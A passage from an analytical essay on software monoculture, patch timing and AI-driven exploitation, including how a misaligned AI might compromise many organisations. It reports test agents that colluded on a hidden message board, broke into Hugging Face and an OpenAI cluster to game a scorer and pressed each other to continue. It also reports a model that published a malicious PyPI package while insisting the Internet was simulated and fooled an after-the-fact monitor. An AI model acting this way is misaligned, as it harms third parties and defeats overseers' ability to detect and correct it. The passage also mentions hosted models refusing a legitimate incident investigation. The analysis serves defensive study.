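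With downloaded weights, the developer can publish a better version but can't make anyone install it. Existing copies keep the flaw, as do modified models built from them, and the developer may not know who has either. Downloading does have one security advantage, since neither a developer's mistake nor an intruder in its systems can change a model already on someone else's computer.

Replacing the model also leaves an infected agent's files unchanged. In all 90 trials by Zhang and colleagues, the planted text was still there after five restarts because no agent removed it on its own. A retrained hosted model may not follow that text, but someone still has to delete it from each agent's files. Papadopoulos and colleagues warn that if owners clean up their agents at different times, those still infected can reinfect the rest.

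## Can separate defenders patch a shared flaw in time?

Patching ordinary software raises the same difficulty as cleaning up infected agents, because each owner acts at a different time. Suppose a researcher finds the missing length check in the mail program from the opening example and privately tells its maker. By custom, the researcher keeps quiet for about 90 days while the maker writes and tests a patch. The town's bank installs the patch on the night of its release, the hospital spends two weeks checking that it doesn't interfere with patient records, and the waterworks waits for its monthly maintenance.

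An attacker can get ahead of the defenders in two ways. The first is to find the flaw before the researcher does, which makes it a zero-day and leaves the whole town exposed. The second is to wait for Tuesday's patch, compare the new version with the old one, notice the added length check and write an exploit that works against everyone who hasn't installed the patch. The release therefore protects the bank, which installs it promptly, but puts the waterworks in more danger than before until it does the same.

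### What a few days are worth

If owners patch half of the remaining unpatched machines every 30 days, the share still vulnerable after *t* days is 2^(−*t*/30). If automatic updates patch half of those remaining every day instead, the share is 2^(−*t*).

| Days since the patch | Open, if halved every 30 days | Open, if halved every day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 50% |
| 5 | 89% | 3% |
| 30 | 50% | About 1 in a billion |

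If a million machines run the program and a fast worm starts on day 5, it finds about 891,000 vulnerable machines if patching is slow and 31,000 if patching is fast. If the worm starts before there is a patch, it finds all million in both cases.

### How long each stage takes

The time software makers take to patch reported flaws has hardly changed in ten years. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, examined 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' findings to software makers and gives them 120 days to respond. For the flaws that makers fixed, the median time from report to patch was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. Google patches its Chrome browser faster, with a median of 36 to 45 days for flaws reported by outsiders in 2026.

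Owners then take weeks more to install patches. Verizon's annual study of data breaches, which covered more than 13,000 organisations in 2025, found that the median time to patch a vulnerability fully was 43 days, up from 32 the year before, as CyberScoop reports. The organisations fully fixed only 26 percent of the vulnerabilities on the US cybersecurity agency CISA's list of those known to be exploited, down from 38 percent. (The two figures must count different things, because a median of 43 days would otherwise mean that at least half were fixed.) One reason is that organisations had more to patch. Tenable, which contributed data to the study, says in *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) that the number of listed vulnerabilities to patch rose by nearly 50 percent in 2025.

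Automatic updates are faster, though sometimes by less than expected. Lbath and colleagues cite measurements on 8.4 million vulnerable machines, in which silent updates took 27 days to reach half of them and manual updates took 41. Microsoft's Autopatch service is much faster, getting a patch to 90 percent of registered devices in seven days, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows AI needs hours, not weeks, to build exploits*. At a constant rate, the number of unpatched machines would halve about every two days. In practice the rollout is staged, and some machines restart only when Autopatch forces them to on day 11.

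The attackers' times are harder to pin down, and the published medians range from days to most of a year.

| Study | Which flaws it counts | Median time from publication to known exploitation | Already exploited by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lbath and colleagues | Those CISA listed within 90 days of publication, 2022 to 2026 | 2 to 5 days, depending on the year | 24 to 30% |
| Garrity | 495 first known to be exploited in the first half of 2026 | 80 days | 23% |
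| Bonhomme and Dulaunoy | Those with dated evidence in open records, all years | 298 days, leaving out those exploited earlier | About 3% |

*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) uses the records of the security company VulnCheck. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), of Luxembourg's computer incident centre, combined several public catalogues in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*. The studies disagree mostly because they include different flaws. Lbath and colleagues leave out anything that took more than 90 days, so their median has to be short. The other two include old flaws that were first exploited, or first reported as exploited, years later.

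The exploitation dates are also unreliable. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy traced each date to its source and found that 40 percent of those in their first measurement were actually the dates when someone published exploit code. Correcting this cut the number of flaws "exploited before disclosure" from 458 to 86. Most of the remaining dates record when a catalogue listed the flaw, which may be long after the first attack. Headlines about attackers suddenly becoming faster deserve some suspicion until it is clear what the dates refer to.

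The share exploited before a patch existed is even less certain, because a flaw's publication date doesn't show when it was patched. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found dated evidence of a patch for only 15.7 percent of 3,758 exploited flaws. After excluding days on which a catalogue imported a backlog, they had 366 flaws for which they could tell whether the patch or the exploitation came first. Exploitation was recorded first in 59 of these, or 16 percent, by a median of 7.6 days. The security firm Mandiant gives a far higher figure for 2023, when 97 of the 138 exploited flaws it tracked were zero-days. Mandiant also estimates that the average attack in 2025 came seven days before the patch, compared with 63 days after it in 2018 and 2019. The 2025 average includes both zero-days, some exploited long before anyone noticed, and flaws that attackers learned about from the patch, so it doesn't mean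 that a typical patch comes a week too late.

A reasonable estimate is that attackers have already used about a quarter of exploited flaws by the day the flaws are published. Faster patching can help with the rest. All these figures cover only flaws known to have been exploited, which are a small minority. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck added 1.4 newly exploited flaws to its list for every hundred published.

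Faster patching does little against a zero-day that stays secret. An older study by Bilge and Dumitraş, cited by Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, used records from 11 million machines to identify 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure. The exploitation went on for an average of 312 days before each flaw was disclosed. If the number of unpatched machines then halves every 30 days, the average machine waits another 43 days for its patch, for a total exposure of 355 days. If the number halved every day, the total would be 313 days, only 12 percent less. However, attackers usually kept these exploits for a few targets. The volume of attacks rose by up to 100,000 times after disclosure, when fast patching does help.

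### One patch for a million machines

If a maker spends a million dollars finding and fixing a flaw, the cost is one dollar per machine when a million machines run the product and ten dollars when 100,000 do. The cost of an exploit per machine also falls as more machines run the product. A monoculture therefore extends the reach of both the patch and the exploit, and whoever acts first benefits.

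An attacker can send an exploit to any machine within reach, but installing a patch requires the cooperation of someone who controls the machine. Cloud providers control their own machines, so they were able to close some of the flaws described earlier for all customers within days. Automatic updates give the maker of an ordinary program nearly the same control.

Android phones from different manufacturers can share flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, but each manufacturer has to adapt and deliver the fix for its own models. An attacker can study the public Linux fix before the phones receive it. *Aftershock* (2026) describes AI-built exploits for kernel flaws that these phones share and puts the cost at hundreds of dollars per exploit.

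The delay in patching a shared flaw tends to grow with the number of companies that have to act. If ten manufacturers each have an independent 90 percent chance of delivering a patch within a month, the chance that all ten will is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent. When sellers share a component, variety among them mainly slows the repair.

### AI finds flaws faster than people fix them

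In April, Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing, which gave a group of companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public. The first partners included Microsoft, Apple, Google, Amazon's cloud business and the Linux Foundation. Mythos had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Six weeks later, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand. Mozilla alone found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model.

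One of the flaws was in wolfSSL, an encryption library in billions of devices. Mythos built an exploit that would let an attacker forge the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, so a fake bank site would look genuine. wolfSSL's developers have fixed the flaw, but every company that built the library into a product still has to pass the fix on to its customers.

Firefox was an easy case because Mozilla was repairing its own code. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 free software projects, many with volunteer maintainers, and some maintainers asked it to slow its reports because they needed more time to write patches. By late May, maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported. Anthropic says such a flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, but that average presumably covers only flaws already patched, and the hard ones take longer.

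The public tally kept by Anthropic (2026) stood as follows on 2 November.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates produced by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers of 680 projects | 5,087 |
| Patched by the maintainers | 629 |

More than half of the reports went directly to maintainers without outside review, so some of the 5,087 may be mistaken. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that many others were duplicates, which the company stopped counting in November. Still, maintainers have fixed only about one in eight, and users may not have installed those fixes.

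Whether maintainers fix a reported flaw seems to depend heavily on how the report reaches them. Lbath and colleagues calculated that maintainers had fixed 25 percent of Anthropic's reports that an outside firm had checked first and 5 percent of those sent directly. The developers of Google's AI system Big Sleep sent outside maintainers only 87 reports, and maintainers fixed 82 of them. The two companies' programmes looked at different software, so their fix rates aren't directly comparable. Slow patching also predates today's AI. Between 2019 and 2023, maintainers fixed only 26 percent of reports from syzbot, an automated tester that uses no language model, within 90 days.

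Leaving thousands of reported flaws unfixed is dangerous if attackers can find them too. Lbath and colleagues cite an estimate that other people rediscover about 5.7 percent of privately held zero-days each year. At that rate, someone else would find about 64 of Anthropic's 4,458 unfixed flaws in any 90 days. The estimate dates from when people did most of the searching. If attackers search the same code with a similar model, they will probably find many of the same flaws, and keeping flaws secret for 90 days will offer less protection than it used to.

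Garrity thinks the danger is overhyped. Of 1,061 flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery, only 14, or 1.3 percent, are known to have been exploited, about the same share as for all flaws. That is good evidence that flaws found by AI aren't unusually attractive to attackers. It is weak evidence of how many flaws attackers find with AI themselves, since those wouldn't appear in a list of flaws disclosed by defenders. Garrity also complained that Anthropic's public ledger had never grown beyond its first 1,611 entries, which was fair in the summer, but by November the ledger had 7,349.

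The owners' workload is growing. The number of publicly recorded vulnerabilities rose from 39,638 in the first ten months of 2025 to 89,749 in the same months of 2026, according to Lbath and colleagues, and the share rated high or critical also rose. Fewer than 3 percent of the 2026 records list an AI system as the finder, but most list no tool at all, so it is not yet known how much of the increase is due to AI. There is no sign so far that the increase will end once AI has searched the existing code, as some people expect. Among serious flaws whose age is known, those at least ten years old turned up 6 to 11 times as often between July and October 2026 as in 2025.

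### From patch to exploit in hours

An expert used to need weeks to work backwards from a patch to an exploit. In a 2020 analysis by Mandiant, 16 of 25 flaws took a month or longer to be exploited. Anthropic tested how quickly its models could turn patches into exploits, using 18 patches for Firefox and 21 for the Windows kernel.

Mythos Preview took about twelve hours to build eight Firefox exploits that ran an attacker's code. The Decoder reports that it had the first within an hour of the fix becoming public, 18 days before Mozilla shipped the fix in a Firefox release. Firefox's code is open, so anyone could read the fix during those 18 days, but even perfect automatic updates wouldn't have helped users because Mozilla hadn't released it yet.

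The Windows test was harder because Microsoft doesn't publish its source code. Mythos had to compare the compiled programs before and after the patch. The Decoder reports that it triggered 18 of the 21 flaws in under six hours and turned eight into complete exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. The eight cost about $15,700, or roughly $2,000 each. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Turns N-Days Into N-Hours With Rapid Exploit Creation*, Mythos finished them all within 18 hours, before Autopatch would have updated a single device.

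These were laboratory exploits, and the Windows ones work only for someone who already has an account on the machine. A real attacker must also find targets, deliver the code and avoid detection. But the test removes what used to be the slowest step, which makes fast patching much less effective. When an exploit took 30 days to write, owners who halved their number of unpatched machines every day had almost none left by the time it was ready. If it takes 18 hours, they still have 59 percent. Owners who need 30 days to patch half their machines were already badly exposed, and their unpatched share rises from 50 to 98 percent.

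Other models besides Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview can also build exploits quickly. Anthropic's public models built some with their safeguards turned off. Lbath and colleagues report that GLM 5.3, a model whose weights anyone can download, developed complete exploits about as often as Mythos Preview, in 12 percent of 410 attempts compared with 14 percent. GLM 5.3 came out four months after Mythos Preview reached Anthropic's partners. It also produced attacks on six Firefox releases using only information that was public when each release came out.

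Real-world attacks haven't visibly sped up to match. Lbath and colleagues found no clear change in the time from disclosure to attack, and the median time for public exploit code to appear rose to 5 days in 2026, from 1 or 2 in previous years. VulnCheck's median fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80, but the number of flaws exploited within 31 days of publication stayed at about 200 per half year. The security company Rapid7 found that the average time to a CISA listing fell from 61 days to 28.5, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure*. Either attackers aren't yet using these abilities on a large scale, or the catalogues miss the attacks in which they do. The second possibility is hard to exclude because of how the catalogues get their dates.

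In June, CISA (2026) shortened its deadlines for US federal agencies, ordering them to fix the most dangerous flaws quickly and letting the others wait. The limits range from 3 to 60 days, according to Inside Privacy. Three days is very fast for a large organisation, but it is still four times as long as Mythos needed for its eight Windows exploits. Rushed updates can also cause damage, as the CrowdStrike outage showed. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) recommends that organisations first measure how long they take to patch, then decide which checks are necessary and which are only habit.

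### A head start for defenders

If the same model can find flaws for attackers and defenders, its developer can try to let defenders use it first. A 2025 proposal sets out three degrees of this approach, called differential access. Developers would offer weaker abilities to everyone, give vetted users managed access to riskier ones, and deny the most dangerous to all but a few. The argument is that developers usually consider how criminals might misuse an ability but overlook which defenders need it. Withholding it from everyone leaves defenders unprepared when attackers get something similar elsewhere.

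Under this proposal, the developer also weighs how much each defender's work protects other people. The maker of a common operating system ranks near the top because one repair there reaches millions of machines. A small hospital is harder to help. Its patients depend on it, but it may have nobody who could use the model safely, and it mostly needs someone to install existing patches. Anthropic has since said that Glasswing will shift its support from finding flaws towards fixing them and getting the patches deployed.

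The value of a head start depends on its length. Suppose defenders report a flaw on the first day, the software maker takes 96 to 119 days to fix it, and owners then patch half the remaining machines every 43 days. After four months, the lead that Mythos had over GLM 5.3, between 66 and 95 percent of the machines would still be vulnerable. After eight months, the typical lag of open models on security benchmarks, 9 to 14 percent would be. If the maker fixed the flaw in two weeks, only 18 percent would still be vulnerable after four months. This calculation is crude and covers only flaws that get fixed, but it suggests that a lead of a few months helps mainly makers who can fix flaws and deliver patches quickly.

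In August 2026, the companies building these models warned in OpenAI's open letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense* that "we have a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses" before far more widespread and sophisticated attacks arrive "in the coming months". OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other companies signed the letter, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

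The letter asks every organisation to work on its defences as urgently as it would respond to an incident, fix its worst weaknesses first and protect what it can't patch by other means, such as tighter access. It also asks governments to pay for essential services that lack staff, and AI companies to provide model access, money and practical help. TechInformed points out that the letter contains no deadlines or binding commitments. Several signatories sell the AI tools it recommends, and some built the models that created the urgency. Those are reasons to want firmer promises from them, though the tests with patches suggest that the warning is sound.

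The window for defenders may already have been closing when the letter appeared. In *The Defender's Window*, Brockman explains that OpenAI had earlier restricted its models' cyber abilities to trusted defenders, but that other companies had since released open models with such abilities. Nobody can withdraw an open model once it has been released.

### One fast product or ten slow ones?

A common product with a rich maker and automatic updates can be safer than several products whose owners patch by hand. Suppose again that a country has a million machines. In one case, they all run the same product, and updates halve the number of vulnerable machines each day. In the other, they are split evenly among ten products that share no flaws, and owners patch them at the 30-day pace. The table shows how many machines a single exploit can compromise in each case.

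| When the exploit is ready | One product, fast updates | Ten products, slow patching |
|---|---|---|
| Before any patch | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| 18 hours after the patch | 595,000 | 98,000 |
| 5 days after | 31,000 | 89,000 |
| 30 days after | None | 50,000 |

The two arrangements lose the same number of machines to each exploit when attackers need about three and a half days to produce it. If attackers need longer, the common product loses fewer. This was usually the case when exploits took weeks, and it explains much of the success of automatic updates. If attackers need only hours, or find the flaw before defenders do, the ten products do much better. So far, AI has sped up attackers more than defenders.

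The comparison slightly understates the case for variety, since ten products with equally fast updates would do better at every point. It is doubtful that small makers can update that fast, especially if AI companies give large makers access first. The comparison also understates the case for the common product, because an attacker may write more than one exploit. With ten exploits ready 18 hours after the patches, the country with ten products would lose 983,000 machines. Ten exploits were a serious expense at the million dollars each in the earlier example, but they cost only $20,000 at $2,000 each, the price of Mythos's Windows exploits.

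Defenders therefore benefit from a common product when its maker or an honest researcher finds the flaw first, nobody outside can see the fix before the update goes out, and the maker can install it without waiting for the owners. Browsers and cloud services come fairly close to meeting these conditions, although the Firefox test shows how seeing the fix early can remove the defenders' advantage. Attackers benefit when the flaw stays unreported or the owners have to do the patching. Medical devices and industrial control systems often have fixed maintenance dates or software that only the supplier may change, so an exploit could reach them within hours of a patch's release, months before they receive the patch.

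## Could a misaligned AI open much of a society at once?

A thief with a working exploit wants money and a spy wants particular files, so neither has much reason to break into everything. A misaligned AI might, if access to many computers helped it with whatever it was pursuing or made it harder to switch off. For it to open much of a society at once, five things would have to be true:

1. The AI has an exploit for something that very many organisations share.
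2. It can reach most of the places where that thing runs.
3. The exploit works despite differences in how organisations have set things up.
4. The AI finishes before people notice it, shut it out or install a patch.
5. The access gives it lasting control of something that matters.

The five steps are not independent, because a very capable AI would be better at all of them, so multiplying their separate probabilities understates the chance that all five succeed. If each step has a 70 percent chance, multiplying gives 17 percent. But suppose the AI is equally likely to be strong enough to manage each step 95 percent of the time or so weak that it manages each only 45 percent of the time. Each step still has a 70 percent chance on average, but the chance of all five is 40 percent. These numbers are invented, but multiplying the averages is an error similar to assuming that ten products with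 a common library fail separately.

Two incidents that came to light in the summer of 2026 come closest so far to testing the argument. In both, AI models being tested on their hacking skills attacked or misused a hub that many other organisations rely on.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Developers all over the world download AI models and datasets from Hugging Face. In early July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to exploit a given flaw in a program to obtain a secret piece of text. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without Internet access. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an outside evaluator of AI models, found that about 1,200 of them set up a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part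 in an attack on Hugging Face.

Perhaps a third of the ExploitGym tasks are impossible as written, and agents stuck on these attacked Hugging Face in the hope of finding clues about how to fool the program that would score them. METR had an AI model sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model classed 97 as interested in the scoring program, 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 in credentials or equipment that the agents could share. METR didn't have time to check these classifications in detail. The attack gained the agents nothing, because they had already worked out how to obtain the secret texts, and OpenAI's scoring program would have accepted those. Fortune (2026) quoted Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical account, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

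On the morning of 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the Internet. About 30 hours later, another was running its own commands on the company's servers, with the help of previously unknown flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of servers, gained full control of one, and obtained limited private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. Between 13 and 19 July, agents also became administrators of a research cluster at OpenAI.

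The worst possibility was that the agents would alter something that other people download. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, and the company verified that its published software was clean. It issued that notice on 16 July, while still working out whether the break-in had affected customers' data. The agents held 14 sets of credentials with permission to change files, so they could probably have altered whatever those accounts had published. They were looking for information about a test, and nothing in METR's account suggests they considered spreading to Hugging Face's users.

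Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut the agents out by 13 July, about two days after they first ran code there. OpenAI's security monitoring didn't detect the activity until 19 July, 68 days after the first known message between agents, which one left during training on 12 May. An internal team had seen some of this activity in late May, but the people who later handled the security response didn't know what it meant. Luck may also have limited the damage. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators METR identified, stopped running at the same moment, and METR doesn't know why.

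### A malicious package on PyPI

The other hub was PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. In an exercise, Anthropic had asked Claude Mythos 5 to break into a fictional company. The model was told it had no Internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left it connected. Anthropic's September assessment describes how Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, expecting an employee of the fictional company to install it.

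Fifteen computers installed the package. Anthropic believes all belonged to security companies that automatically install new packages to inspect them. One leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to enter that company's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

The package was new, so no existing product depended on it. The npm worm of 2025 was more dangerous in this respect because it added itself to packages that people already used. Mythos 5 wasn't trying to reach many people, so the incident is weak evidence of how far a package would have spread if it had tried.

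As in the OpenAI case, the aim was to complete a test. Mythos 5 worked alone and didn't hide what it was doing. In its written reasoning, it kept describing the Internet as a simulation, and Anthropic at first accepted this explanation. Anthropic later concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it carry on. When researchers replayed parts of the run with stronger signs that the Internet was real, the model acknowledged that possibility more often but went ahead about as often as before. It abandoned the upload only when a message stated that the server was live on the public Internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22 percent of replays.

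Such incidents appear to be rare. Anthropic found three, including this one, in its first review of 141,006 test runs. It found a fourth in August while gathering records for METR, then searched about 481 million records and found no others of similar or greater severity. This is mildly reassuring about ordinary use, though in most of those records the model had no reason to attack anyone.

### How well do the five steps hold up?

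The evidence is strongest that a misaligned AI could find the exploit. Mythos Preview had already found serious flaws in every major operating system and browser, but Anthropic had asked it to look. The agents at Hugging Face took less than two days to find previously unknown flaws in a company's live systems, which nobody had asked them to attack. An AI that can do this once can probably collect several exploits before using any of them.

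Reaching most copies of the software is harder. Firewalls protected many machines from WannaCry, and they would also obstruct an AI that attacked organisations one by one. Taking over a hub would work better, because organisations bring the attack through their own firewalls when they download an update. Both incidents show that AI models can get into hubs or publish harmful code through them, but neither shows a model getting from a hub to most of its users. That would also require the harmful code to pass whatever checks the hub and its users make.

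Local differences have often limited attacks, as when WannaCry's exploit failed on Windows 10. An AI can examine each target and change its approach, which a worm with a fixed program can't do, but adapting takes time. If an agent needs an hour to tailor the attack to one organisation, 1,000 agents need 100 hours, or about four days, to get through 100,000 organisations. Slammer needed ten minutes because it did the same thing everywhere. The more an AI has to adapt, the longer defenders have to notice it, unless it prepares each break-in quietly and does the damage later.

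Detection took anywhere from less than an hour at PyPI to 68 days at OpenAI. The AI was not trying very hard to stay hidden from people in any of these cases. METR found that agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, but rarely and only weakly about avoiding human notice. An AI that wanted to stay hidden might go undetected for longer, so the two days at Hugging Face are probably a poor guide to how long it would take to catch one.

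Keeping control is the weakest step. Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials, and the agents lost their access. An organisation that still has its buildings, staff and clean backups can usually do the same, however painful it is. But a clean-up can fail. OpenAI's staff rebuilt the service the agents had been misusing and wiped the agents' messages, but the agents regained Internet access and started a new message board as soon as testing resumed.

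An AI that only wanted to disable things could do so without keeping control of them, as NotPetya did. An AI might also keep control indirectly, by holding something that the owners could not do without. Neither incident tested this, because the AI did not try to keep anything from its owners in either case.

### From a million organisations to 81,000

Even an exploit for a very popular product doesn't reach everyone who uses it. The numbers below are invented, and each percentage applies to the organisations remaining after the row above.

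| Filter | Share that passes | Organisations left |
|---|---|---|
| All organisations in the country | | 1,000,000 |
| Use the product | 60% | 600,000 |
| Are within the attacker's reach | 30% | 180,000 |
| Have a setup in which the exploit works | 50% | 90,000 |
| Have not installed the patch | 90% | 81,000 |

The exploit gives access to 8 percent of the organisations, although 60 percent use the product. WannaCry and NotPetya similarly infected a smaller share of computers than ran Windows.

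A capable AI could weaken each of these filters. It could use the exploit before anyone had a patch, or adapt it to unusual setups. It could go through a supplier or a hub to reach organisations it can't attack directly. It can't change how many organisations use the product, but it could prepare another exploit for a rival product.

| Change | Organisations opened |
|---|---|
| None | 81,000 |
| No patch exists yet | 90,000 |
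| Another exploit works equally well on the product that the other 40% use | 135,000 |
| The exploit works in 90% of setups | 145,800 |
| The attacker can reach 60% | 162,000 |
| All four | 540,000 |

This attacker gains most from better reach and little from being faster, because nine in ten organisations are already unpatched. Defenders gain more from faster patching than from limiting the attacker's reach. If only a tenth of organisations were still unpatched, the original 81,000 would fall to 9,000, whereas halving the attacker's reach would leave 40,500. Faster patching does nothing against a zero-day until a patch exists.

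By the standard of past attacks, 81,000 organisations is an enormous number, over a hundred times as many as the 700 or more exposed by the theft of Drift's access tokens. Still, the country's other 919,000 organisations would have escaped. Whether the country could cope depends on how much they rely on the compromised ones.

Suppose an exploit opens 8.1 percent of organisations at random, every victim shuts down, and every organisation needs five others to function, such as its bank and its power company. The chance that an organisation and all five of its suppliers escape is 0.919 to the sixth power, or 60 percent, so the exploit could stop 40 percent of all organisations from working. Real victims often keep going in some form, as the NHS did with pen and paper. Real organisations also share suppliers, with thousands using the same few banks and power companies, so the result would depend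 mostly on whether those were among the victims.

Critical organisations might be compromised less often than average. A large bank has more security staff than a small shop and is probably harder to reach. But the operators of critical systems may be slow to patch, as the 2003 report warned. If the country has 1,000 organisations it can't do without and they are compromised at the average rate of 8.1 percent, it loses 81 of them. At a rate of 1 percent it loses ten, which it might replace or repair quickly.

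### When the shared part is the AI itself

A misaligned AI could attack other people's software from outside, as discussed so far, but it could also be the shared component. Organisations would then have installed it themselves and given it access to their mail, code or payments.

| Step | The AI attacks from outside | The misaligned model is already inside |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit | Needs a flaw in the shared software | Needs none for the access it already has |
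| Reach | Has to get past firewalls or through a hub | Covers every organisation that uses the model |
| Local differences | Versions and settings | Instructions, tasks and permissions |
| Time | Has to act before detection or a patch | Can wait, unless the developer withdraws or retrains it |
| Lasting control | Has to survive a clean-up | May last if the owners can't work without the model |

Copies of a model have the same weights, so if training leaves a bad disposition in them, every copy has it. In a small example from the four Anthropic incidents, four separate runs of Claude Opus 4.7 all mistakenly attacked the same real company, whose name resembled that of the fictional target in their exercise.

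The trade-off between one product and ten applies here too. If each model has a 10 percent chance of being misaligned and everybody uses the same one, there is a 10 percent chance that every copy is misaligned. With ten models whose chances are independent, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one is misaligned but only 1 chance in 10 billion that all ten are.

AI safety researchers have argued since 2020 over how alike the AI systems in use will be. Those who expect them to be very similar point out that training a leading model costs far more than running it, so its developer can run a great many copies, and most organisations will find it cheaper to rent one than to train their own. Competitors will probably imitate a method that has already worked, because a failed training run is so expensive. If developers then use each generation of AI to help build the next, each may pass its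 faults on. On this view, nearly all the AI systems in the world at any time will be safe or nearly all will be misaligned, so nobody can rely on the safe ones to keep the misaligned ones in check.

Critics reply that similar methods don't have to produce similar aims, because developers train models further for particular jobs, and a model's aims may depend heavily on this later training. Supporters answer that once a model is general enough, later training mostly determines which job it does and leaves its aims unchanged.

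Recent evidence partly supports both sides. In Anthropic's simulated repeat of the PyPI exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Models from one developer can therefore behave quite differently, and Anthropic found that more alignment training reduced the biased reasoning. But 30 percent is still high, and the newer models showed the same faults in a milder form. Models from different companies also tend to make more similar mistakes as capability increases, which supports those who expect similarity.

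AI advisers inside governments could fail together even if none of them has a bad aim. In *AI in Government*, prue (2025) imagines several governments whose AI advisers all mistake the same minor military drills for preparations for war. Prue calls this scenario "somewhat absurd", but it illustrates how advisers with a common weakness can make the same error on the same day without any plan.

### Would the copies act together?

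Identical weights don't guarantee identical behaviour, because what a copy does also depends on what it has just read. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 individual pieces of evidence from the PyPI incident, they judged 79 percent of the pieces to come from real systems. The copy that had worked through the whole exercise clearly acknowledged this for only 1 percent. The timing of instructions also mattered. A reminder to attack only the systems named in the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90 percent of replays when it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40 percent when it came three turns earlier.

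In an organisation, one copy of a model that answers customers under strict instructions might do nothing harmful, while another with a long and frustrating task looks for a way round the rules. Copies can also have different permissions, which limit harm more dependably because a copy that can't make payments can't steal money even if it tries.

Several conditions therefore limit the inside case too. Suppose that 40 percent of the million organisations use the model, that a quarter of those let it change important systems without a person's approval, and that the copies misbehave in 30 percent of that quarter. That leaves 30,000 organisations. If the copies misbehaved in 80 percent, it would be 80,000. But if only 5 percent of users gave the model that permission, the two figures would fall to 6,000 and 16,000. Owners can decide what a model is allowed to change, even though they can't inspect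 its disposition very well.

The Hugging Face incident is the best evidence so far on whether copies of a model would cooperate. About 95 percent of the attackers ran one internal OpenAI model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. When the attack took off, 533 agents were already established on the message board, and over 90 percent of them joined. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, but METR found only one that refused to take part at all. A few considered alerting a human, but none did.

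Some agents were willing to fail their own tasks to benefit the group, which is more than many people expected from copies with separate goals. Similarity may also have made it easier for agents to find one another. The agent that started the main message board didn't know that a smaller one had appeared five hours earlier, so two groups had come up with much the same idea separately. Agents also understood very terse messages at once, which METR thinks may be because they were the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

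Critics of the idea that copies will cooperate easily had pointed out that people quarrel despite being very similar to one another. The agents also clashed, duplicating work, getting in one another's way and sometimes ignoring requests to stop. OpenAI also found that they picked up goals from one another. When one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code at Hugging Face, another told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline. So a joint attack may not require a bad disposition in every copy, if a few determined copies can persuade the others to join.

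These agents could communicate, but copies inside separate hospitals and banks might not be able to, and would then have to choose the same moment to act without discussing it. They could perhaps all respond to the same public event, though there is no evidence yet that they would.

### Would there be a warning?

People who expect AI systems to be very similar often doubt that a small disaster would come before a large one. Misaligned copies with the same aims could keep quiet until they were strong enough to take over. None would have to act early for fear that a rival AI with different aims would act first.

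Critics answer that some systems will be bad at hiding their aims before any are good at it. The number of copies also makes secrecy difficult. If 100,000 copies are waiting and each independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving itself away on a given day, about ten will do so every day. The chance of a day without a slip is about 1 in 22,000. Keeping a secret on that scale would require copies far more reliable than any current model.

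OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot", and it counts against the idea that AI misbehaviour will stay hidden until it is too late. But the agents involved were cheating on a test and made little effort to deceive people, so the incident is weak evidence about an AI with a longer plan, which would have a reason to behave well during tests. A warning also helps only once somebody understands it, and OpenAI took about two months to understand this one.

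Using the same model for defence would make warnings easier to miss. METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the records of the attack, even though copies of Sol had taken part in it. Sol often accepted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing without question. METR didn't catch Sol lying but couldn't rule that out. Anthropic had a related problem when it tested its monitoring on the old incidents. A monitor that reviews a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the PyPI incident because Mythos 5's reasoning convinced the monitor that everything was simulated, though Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour.

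A defender who depends on one supplier's model may also find that it refuses to help. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading hosted models, their safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company instead used GLM-5.2, an open model it could run on its own computers, and finished in hours what would usually have taken days.

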